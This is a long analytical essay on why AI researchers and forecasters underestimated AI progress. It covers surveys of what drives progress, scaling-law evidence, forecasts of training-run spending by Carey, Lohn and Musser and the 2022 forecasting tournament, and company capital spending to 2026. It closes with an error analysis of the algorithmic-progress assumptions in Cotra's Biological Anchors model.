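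There are other reasons not to rely heavily on either calculation. Funding pays for researchers, hardware and data, so the answer for funding should be consistent with the answers for those three, but it isn't. If halving the budget halved all three, the separate answers would imply a loss of about 70%, well above the 40% that respondents gave for funding. Respondents may also have been drawn towards the sample answers in the questions, which were 20% for funding and both 75% and 20% for hardware. The figures are also medians from about 60 people, who disagreed widely about a quantity with no agreed unit.

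Still, the weights look sensible. The 2016 answers imply elasticities of about 0.5 for both researchers and hardware, close to the 0.55 and 0.45 in the formula for software progress that Tadepalli used in 2026. The match is probably a coincidence, because that formula covers only software, but the respondents don't seem to have neglected compute, since they gave it about the same weight as a recent analyst did.

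### How the answers changed

Training runs had grown enormously by 2022. Compared with 2016, the median respondent that year gave hardware more credit for AI progress and funding slightly less. This is odd because bigger budgets had paid for much of the extra computation. Perhaps the word "funding" made people think of grants and salaries.

Grace and colleagues asked the questions again in October 2023. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in hardware costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. Algorithms had tied with hardware for first place in 2016 and with data for second place in 2022. They fell to joint last in the same fourteen months that the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so researchers seem to have changed their minds about the cause of progress and its speed at about the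 same time.

However, the team doubted its own data because far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggested that some had misunderstood the question. Someone who answered 100% for researchers, for instance, was claiming that a decade with half the staff would have produced no progress. The team also noted in the January 2024 preprint that the answers were spread fairly evenly across the inputs, which counts against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver. In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues kept the hardware result and the doubts but dropped that remark and the ranking of the least important inputs. The hardware result is the safest of these findings, since hardware came first or joint first in all three surveys.

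### The question about future spending

All these answers are about the past. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the full questionnaire, which has no question about future spending on AI. The closest thing to one was an optional box, shown to a small random group of respondents, that asked which considerations had been important in their answers.

The example of a $20 million lab shows the scale of funding the question brought to mind. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly 500 times that lab's annual budget. Respondents who had thought carefully about future funding might have foreseen some of this increase, but in 2023 only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought even to when HLMI would arrive.

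Researchers sometimes considered what more money would do, but their answers were much less enthusiastic. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that people surveyed in 2009 were sceptical about massive funding, especially if it went to relatively few approaches. Their predicted dates for human-level AI barely moved when they imagined funding of $100 billion a year. Funding in the 2020s has been roughly that concentrated, with most of the money going into large neural networks. A 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked what unlimited compute would do, and most respondents expected progress to speed up by 50% or more, according to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024).

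This result is hard to interpret because "or more" could cover a very large speed-up. But if many answers were near 50%, they fit with the 2009 and 2016 surveys. Researchers may have believed that cutting resources would seriously harm progress while adding them would soon stop helping. In that case, they misjudged how strongly progress responds to extra money.

Forecasters were later asked directly about future inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters considered future hardware prices and willingness to spend, among other things.

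### The minority who bet on computation

A few researchers had argued long before this that more computation would keep improving AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of them. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching the human retina would take about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get about 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

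Moravec also attributed AI's disappointing record to how researchers spent money on computing. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but researchers moved to smaller machines and spread the savings across more projects, so the power available to a single AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. On this account, spending per program fell about as fast as the price of computing, and AI never had a fair test.

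Critics had two obvious replies. The first was that the estimate of the brain's computing power could be badly wrong, but if computing power doubles every eighteen months, even a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by only ten years. The second, more serious reply was that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, and nobody knew how to write it. Moravec pointed to chess, where programs had improved along with the hardware, but a sceptic could fairly say that chess is unusually well suited to brute force.

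Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu supplied better evidence in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained neural networks on larger and larger datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each area the error fell along the same kind of curve:

*error = a × m^(−b) + c*

Here *m* is the amount of training data, *b* sets how quickly the error falls as data is added, and *c* is the error that no amount of data removes. A developer could fit the curve to small, cheap experiments and estimate the result of a large one before paying for it. This makes spending much less risky, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress must wait for unpredictable insights.

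Sceptics could also point to the curve. If *b* is 0.1, ten times the data removes only about a fifth of the error above *c*, and halving that error takes about a thousand times the data. And the curve did not show which abilities would come with a lower error. A language model that predicts the next word slightly better might be no closer to writing a program or proving a theorem. In 2017 it was reasonable to conclude from the same results that scaling would become too expensive before it became useful.

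In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the broadest version of the argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their systems, but general methods that could use more computation eventually worked better. Sutton argued that researchers worked as if the computation available to them would stay constant, when it was becoming exponentially cheaper. This is close to the charge that experts neglected inputs, and an expert made it before the boom.

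The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, because people had designed the structure that lets image-recognition networks identify an object wherever it appears in a picture. He also objected that these systems needed far more data than a person does, and that the fall in computing costs on which Sutton relied was slowing. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019) that computation beats human knowledge where data is plentiful, as in Go, where a program can generate its own games, but that human knowledge is needed where data is scarce.

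Welling's point fits the slower progress of robotics since then. Brooks was partly right about hardware, whose price-performance now improves only about 1.3-fold a year. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the growth of computation no longer depends mainly on cheaper chips. Sutton and Brooks argued about the price of computation, and neither based his case on companies being willing to pay so much more for it. Hestness and colleagues did not forecast budgets either, so even the researchers who were most right about computation left out much of the reason it would grow.

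### What researchers thought they lacked

Most researchers had little direct experience of being limited by compute. Gelles and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States, mostly in June 2022, and received 410 complete responses, about two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones. When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

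If a project's budget doubled, about half of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also reported rejecting or abandoning projects for lack of data or staff more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. The preference for hiring may help explain why AI Impacts' respondents rated funding below hardware that same summer, since most of them may also have expected to spend extra money on staff.

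This evidence seems to conflict with AI Impacts' surveys, in which researcher effort came last, because the two groups answered different questions. A person can lack a skilled colleague and still believe that the field as a whole advances mainly through faster computers. Gelles and colleagues found this belief in their sample when they asked what had driven AI progress and what would drive it next.

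| Factor | Strongly agree it drove the past decade | Strongly agree it will drive the next |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

The changes for compute and algorithms are statistically significant. Five months before ChatGPT came out, respondents ranked compute first for the past and algorithms first for the future. They recognized that compute had driven progress but expected its role to shrink. The percentages are the shares of respondents who strongly agreed, so they don't measure how much progress respondents credited to each factor. Expecting more from algorithms was a mistake only if algorithms then contributed less than respondents expected, or if algorithms improved mainly because companies spent more on research.

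The average also hides differences between respondents. Those who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and were more likely to agree that it had driven progress and would continue to do so. Part of this is self-selection, because researchers without much compute choose work that doesn't need it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of compute was already holding back work on large, general models, but conclude that this affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority was working on the kind of system that later beat the forecasts, and its views have little effect on a median taken across the whole field.

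## Forecasts of how much would be spent

Most forecasters who worked out budgets accepted that scale mattered but doubted that anyone could keep paying for it. The computation used to train the largest AI systems was growing so fast that it seemed bound to become unaffordable within a few years, and by 2022 many forecasters expected the cost of a training run to stay about the same.

### The trend OpenAI found

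The argument about money began with an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018. Its researchers estimated the training compute of well-known AI results since 2012, starting with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards in less than a week. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind announced in 2017, took about 300,000 times as much computation. Over those years the training compute of the largest systems doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year.

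OpenAI later added results going back to 1959 and found that training computation had grown much more slowly before 2012, doubling about every two years. Chips improved at roughly that pace, and booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on how much computation researchers used. Ignoring budgets therefore made little difference to forecasts before 2012 but a large difference afterwards. OpenAI credited some of the faster growth after 2012 to specialised chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

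OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought the limit was a long way off. The hardware for the largest training runs cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies already used most of their neural-network computation to run trained models, so they had a reason to buy many more chips and could use some of them for training. OpenAI called it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term.

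### Carey's ceiling

Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) calculated when the trend would become too expensive to continue. The calculation uses the cost of the largest experiment at the time, the growth rate of that cost, and the most that anyone would pay for an experiment.

Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, at which compute grows tenfold about every 0.97 years. Computation also gets cheaper, which offsets some of the cost. Its price had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but at the recent pace a tenfold fall would take 12 years. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the growth in cost:

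*tenfold rises in cost per year = 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ (years for the price to fall tenfold)*

Carey estimated a tenfold rise in spending every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The footnotes mistakenly treat 0.97 years per tenfold rise as 0.97 tenfold rises per year. Correcting this gives a range of about 1.05 to 1.3 years and brings the final dates forward by half a year at most.

Carey used $10 million as the present cost, an estimate for AlphaGo Zero that included the experiments before the final run. The evidence was rough. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. At Google's public cloud prices, the final run would also have cost about $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that.

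Carey assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of the country's annual output, or $200 billion, on one AI experiment, because it had spent about 1% on the Manhattan Project and about half that share on Apollo at its peak. Carey based the limit for private companies on the research budgets of Amazon and Google, each around $20 billion a year.

*years until the ceiling = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ present cost) × years per tenfold rise*

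Spending would have to increase tenfold 4.3 times to go from $10 million to the government ceiling of $200 billion. At the trend's pace, that would take 5 to 6 years, until 2023 or 2024. Reaching the company ceiling of $20 billion would take 3.3 tenfold increases, or 3.5 to 4.5 years, until between early 2022 and early 2023.

Large errors in the inputs change these dates only slightly. A spending ceiling ten times as high would extend the trend by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI has since estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training cost about $600,000, a seventeenth of Carey's figure, and starting from that estimate would add less than two years. Even if new hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four more years. Carey concluded that it could continue for 3.5 to 10 years unless AI made the whole economy grow at an extraordinary rate. OpenAI's Greg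 Brockman had just told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

Carey did not think the ceiling made fast progress unlikely. If the trend held for another 3.5 years, the largest experiment would use enough computation to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, by a mid-range estimate of what that takes. Carey thought human-level AI might require roughly that much computation.

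The calculation proves that growth of tenfold a year has to end soon, but it does not show where spending will settle afterwards. Spending on a single run had room to grow 2,000-fold, from $10 million to $20 billion. At 2.4 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the cost of large training runs has grown, that would take nearly nine years. Some later forecasters cited Carey's ceiling as a reason to expect almost no growth.

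### The pause and the case that growth was over

After 2018 the trend did seem to stop. According to Carey's post, AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3,640. Compute had therefore less than doubled in 31 months, while the trend would have produced about nine doublings.

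Cost growth also paused, and for longer. The table shows some of Epoch AI's cost estimates, in 2023 dollars, for the most expensive models of their time.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 | $600,000 |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | $4 million |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |
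| Megatron-Turing (Microsoft, Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | $4 million |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3 million |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million |

From December 2019 to November 2022, the record price of a training run stayed at about $4 million, but compute kept rising because each dollar bought more of it. Whether growth in compute ever paused depends on one data point, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's figure for its training compute is about 250 times lower than OpenAI's, perhaps because it leaves out the games the program played against itself to produce its training data. If Epoch AI is right, AlphaGo Zero was an outlier in OpenAI's series, and the 3.4-month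 doubling time overstated the growth from the start.

Lohn and Musser (2022) made the fullest case that the growth could not last. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they extended OpenAI's trend line and priced it at the rates Google charged for its AI chips. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computation halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP less than a year later than that.

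Lohn and Musser also considered two physical limits, the supply of chips and the coordination between them. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, and that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would have needed every one of those chips for three years. The largest models also no longer fitted on one chip, and developers had to split each copy of Megatron-Turing across 280. Chips that share a model spend time passing results to one another, and Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

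They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and they were right. By July 2025, continuing the trend would have required about a thousand times as much computation as Grok 4 used. But they also argued that progress would now depend mostly on better algorithms and narrower applications, and advised governments to invest in talent rather than try to outspend rivals on computing. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 into products. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

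Their own figures allowed for this. They had calculated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million, and that a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost $2 billion and need 0.2% of the chips going into data centres each year. They thought a country could afford the $2 billion. The growth rate had to fall, but spending could still rise several-hundredfold before it reached the limits they described.

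### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, trying both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. One question was how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

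For 2024, the median superforecaster predicted spending of $35 million and the median expert $60 million. Rose Hadshar calculated the annual growth in spending that the forecasts implied up to 2050, which was 6.4% to 11% for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts. She compared these rates with Epoch AI's assumption of 34% to 91%, which was based on past trends.

The median superforecaster's answers imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Starting from $35 million in 2024, spending would reach about $300 million in 2050. Spending on Grok 4 had passed that figure by July 2025.

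The samples were small, with just over 30 superforecasters and between 14 and 21 experts answering the questions on AI inputs. About a third of the experts worked in unrelated fields such as climate or nuclear risk, and too few AI specialists took part to analyse separately. The tournament is therefore good evidence of the views of careful generalists but only weak evidence of those of AI researchers.

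In their written explanations, forecasters with low numbers mostly took the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. Several noted that the price of the largest training run had stayed around $10 million for years. One team pointed out that a model on OpenAI's trend line should have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It also cited Carey's post, reasoning that the trend would reach $200 billion in 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budgets of even the biggest companies.

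Forecasters also pointed to the fall in technology shares in 2022 and to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and one team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over". Some thought that better algorithms and cheaper chips would let developers spend less. Others cited a recent DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla, which had found that developers were building models too large for the data they trained them on. Because good text was running short, these forecasters expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. A few suspected that recent spending had been "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon cut back.

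The teams also recorded arguments for higher numbers, which have held up much better. One was that AI would create value, which would attract money. Another was that rich companies were competing hard to develop and sell it. Forecasters who gave high numbers assumed that spending would climb quickly towards the budgets of technology companies and the cost of past megaprojects.

Disagreement about spending ceilings was only part of the gap between the two camps. If spending grows at 9% a year from $35 million, it never comes near the budget of a large company. Carey's post gave the forecasters who expected such slow growth a reason to reject OpenAI's trend, and they predicted near-stagnation instead. Most of their other arguments were doubts that bigger models would be worth the money.

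### How the forecasts turned out

GPT-4's training cost passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed. The forecasts' accuracy at the end of 2024 depends on which training runs count. The most expensive model released by then in Epoch AI's table was Llama 3.1, at about $50 million. Compared with that, the experts were close and the superforecasters were about 30% too low. But the question also covered unreleased models. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of GPT-4.5 and its other released models, including an estimated $400 million on GPT-4.5. Compared with the GPT-4.5 estimate, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of about eleven and the experts by a factor of nearly seven.

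The 2024 medians were still reasonable guesses. If the cost of a run had grown 2.4 times a year from $4 million in October 2022, it would have reached about $27 million at the end of 2024, so both groups' medians were above the long-run trend. The groups' larger mistake was to expect growth to become very slow after that.

The tournament's AI capability questions have clearer results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and gives no result for spending. Three of the AI questions asked about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI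 reached that level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score achieved | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score achieved | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score achieved | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters, who had also forecast lower spending, were more surprised by what AI could do.

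The superforecasters' climate forecasts suggest that this result doesn't just reflect caution about every new technology. Both superforecasters and domain experts expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the average individual did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. For AI spending, extending the trend would have been far more accurate than predicting no change.

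Underestimating spending can change a forecast substantially. Hadshar put the tournament's figures into a version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model that gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. The superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress moved the median to 2065, and the experts' figures moved it to 2052. Growth in spending accounted for the largest share of the difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress.

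But the superforecasters did not believe the model's answer even when it used their own inputs. With those inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while in a survey at the end of the tournament they put the chance at 3.75%. Correcting their budget forecasts would have changed the model's output by decades but might have done little to change their own views.

### What companies spent

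By 2026 companies were spending on a scale that few forecasters had publicly considered. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which own many of the world's largest data centres. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and more than four-fifths of what they spent in all of 2024. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they had expected in January.

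Four companies spent more in a single quarter than the $200 billion that Carey had thought the US government might manage for one AI experiment. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because capital spending pays for buildings, power and equipment that last for years and serve many customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of the money goes on reserving future capacity and maintaining existing systems. Still, in May 2026 Epoch AI described worldwide capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year, the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for annual spending on all hardware worldwide.

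AI developers' own bills have risen even faster. By late 2026 Anthropic's compute bill was running at about 90 times its 2023 level. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from $7 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the world's AI computing capacity, estimated from chip sales, grew 2.6 times in a year.

The 2018 and 2022 calculations assumed that a company could spend at most some share of its research budget or cash. Companies have since found ways to spend more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would require them to draw on savings or outside finance. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion,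 and investors covered the shortfall. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

Supply shortages now seem to limit spending at least as much as a lack of money does. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Lohn and Musser considered chip supply as well as price and were right that it would matter, but they expected it to matter for a single enormous model. Companies instead spread their chips across customers, experiments and many smaller models.

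### Why the largest run understates investment

Both Carey and the tournament asked about the cost of the largest single experiment. That cost has grown far more slowly than total spending, and even people who expected a boom overestimated it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports a prediction made that year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on one training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two more years. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run by then had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars and hardly more than Grok 4 had cost a year earlier. Over the same year the four companies' capital spending nearly doubled.

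Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts hardware costs only for the share of the hardware's life that a training run uses up. If a cluster of chips lasts four years and a run takes three months, the estimate includes a sixteenth of the purchase price, but the company has to pay all of it. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion before it opens. Staff are also a large expense, at 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 47–67% for hardware and a small remainder for energy.

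Most of the research computation also happens before the final run. Companies test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, about 10% of it on final runs. They compared this with two Chinese developers that had published accounts when they listed on the stock market, Z.ai and MiniMax, where final runs took 12.3% and 22.6% of research computation. The exact shares are uncertain because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but all three companies spent most of the money on work other than final runs. These shares exclude the computation that companies use to serve customers.

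Anthropic's models show how far apart the two measures can be. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Grok 4 took about five times that many in 2025. Denain and Wu's method gives a rough price:

*cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

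Their chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves a quarter of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Anthropic's chips and prices differ, but it is around 2% of the company's compute bill for a single quarter. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so the real gap may be wider.

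Even an exact forecast of the cost of the largest training run would have missed most of the growth in investment. This matters for predicting when human-level AI will arrive if the other spending also speeds up progress, as spending on experiments plausibly does. Spending on serving customers contributes less directly, by bringing in revenue that funds further investment.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

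GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so OpenAI must have committed most of the money for it before knowing that ChatGPT would succeed. The first tenfold increase in the cost of a training run was therefore a bet based on GPT-3 and on experiments showing that larger models performed better in a predictable way.

Other developers mostly waited until after ChatGPT to spend heavily. In Epoch AI's table, no model released before ChatGPT cost more than about $4 million. By the end of 2023, Google, Amazon, the American startup Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had each released a model costing $8 million or more, and Google's cost $30 million. GPT-3 had been public for two and a half years before ChatGPT appeared and had not set off a similar rise in spending, so the wider boom looks like a response to a product that people wanted to use.

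Someone who knew in 2022 that such a product was coming could have predicted the boom. OpenAI had said in 2018 that training runs would keep growing if there was enough economic incentive, and forecasters who argued for high numbers in the tournament repeated the point. In the Biological Anchors report of 2020, Cotra had forecast that a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. This was correct to within a factor of about two, though she thought it less likely after technology shares fell in 2022. She made the forecast without secret information, by combining the OpenAI trend with the cash that technology companies already had and a belief that deep learning would keep producing good results.

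Forecasters disagreed mainly about whether the spending would pay off. They could look up how much money companies had, and nobody seriously doubted that Google could afford a $1 billion experiment. Whether Google would want to run one depended on what larger models could do, so a forecast of spending was also a forecast of capability. The tournament's superforecasters were consistent on the two. They put the chance of an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 at 2.3%, so they had little reason to expect a company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one model.

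## The case that algorithms were the larger error

In the most carefully documented AI forecast of 2020, Ajeya Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025 and was right to within a factor of about two, but the date her model gave for human-level AI now looks a decade or two late. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes this error to algorithms improving much faster than Cotra had assumed. If he is right, investment was not the main source of her error.

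### How the Biological Anchors model works

Because nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020, Cotra began by making several estimates, which she called anchors. The more plausible ones start from the computing power of the human brain and scale it by the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme adds up the computation done by every animal brain over the course of evolution. She combined the anchors, weighting each by how likely she thought it was. By Alexander's account, the combined estimate was about twelve powers of ten above the roughly 10^23 operations it took to train GPT-3.

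Cotra projected how much developers would spend on the largest training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed. Multiplying these together gives effective compute, and the forecast date is the year in which the largest affordable run meets the requirement. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) gives her median as 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved it to about 2040.

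Alexander puts the growth she expected in effective compute at 3.6 times a year. At that pace, compute would grow by twelve powers of ten in about 22 years, by 2042. Her median was later because she expected spending growth to slow once a single run cost a noticeable share of national output. The years since 2020 are therefore a fair test of the growth rates she assumed, but they provide little evidence about her ceiling on spending, which no training run has come near.

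In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Cotra's at the foundation Open Philanthropy, kept her accounting and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median about ten years earlier. Like Cotra, he assumed that developers would reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging the kind of system they already had.

### How much of the error each input explains

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in these models with the rates Epoch AI had measured by then. Alexander's diagnosis is based on that comparison.

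| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's measurement | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 3.0 |

The figure 3.6 appears twice in the table by coincidence. Cotra expected *effective* compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which is 2.8-fold growth in training compute multiplied by a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms. Epoch AI found that *training* compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year.

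Dividing the error by logarithms gives:

*algorithms' share = log(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ log(10.7 ÷ 3.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 77%*

Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the error on a log scale, and training compute accounts for the rest. Over five years, Cotra's rates fall short of the measured ones by a factor of about 230, which combines a factor of about 65 from algorithms with a factor of less than four from compute.

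Even the compute part of the error may have little to do with budgets. Cotra and Davidson both left out the length of training runs, an omission Alexander calls a reasonable simplification. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which is enough to explain the whole 1.3-fold gap, so Cotra's combined forecast of spending and hardware prices was about right.

The algorithmic error also has the larger effect on the date. Correcting only the algorithmic rate cuts the time needed for twelve powers of ten from 22 years to 13, while correcting only training compute cuts it to 18.

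This result is strong for one forecast but weaker for others. Crox worked mainly on the interactive version of Davidson's model, where effective compute grew only about 2.5 times a year, against about 12 times in the Epoch AI data Crox used. If algorithms again account for a factor of 1.3 in the 2.5, training compute grew about 1.9 times a year in the model and about 4 times in reality. The same logarithmic division gives algorithms 53% of the error and compute 47%. For the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who expected spending to double only about every eight years, spending would account for a larger share of the error.

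Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox's revision shows that reaching this date takes a second correction. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32, because AI systems of 2024 could already do perhaps 2.5% of the work of AI research. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is the average across Crox's scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035.

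The largest correction in Crox's revision was to the estimated difficulty of the goal. It is also the least certain, since Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence. A forecaster who overestimates the requirement by a factor of 10,000 has misjudged how strongly capability responds to compute, and Alexander's comparison of growth rates cannot show that error.

### Why Cotra's rate was low

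Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main component.

Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six leading image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The 2019 network needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required halved roughly every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown found a similar pace in software for scheduling and planning problems, where the time to solve a standard set on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. An older study by Katja Grace of six other fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

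Cotra then lowered the rate, because her sources covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks that large groups of researchers could work on directly. Researchers could not do that for a human-level AI, because nobody had built one. Improvements would have to come indirectly, from methods that happened to transfer, and progress might depend on several partly separate problems, such as vision and movement. She settled on about 1.3 times a year, a halving roughly every two and a half years, and warned that many readers would want to change it.

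That adjustment explains about a third of the algorithmic error, measured in logarithms. The other two-thirds come from the study itself, since even the unadjusted 1.7 was well short of 3.0. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019. The measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the compute savings, and a hard one at the frontier. Some of the most important inventions, such as the Transformer, also save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the scale of a large modern run to two such inventions. An experiment that stops at AlexNet's accuracy mostly misses these gains.

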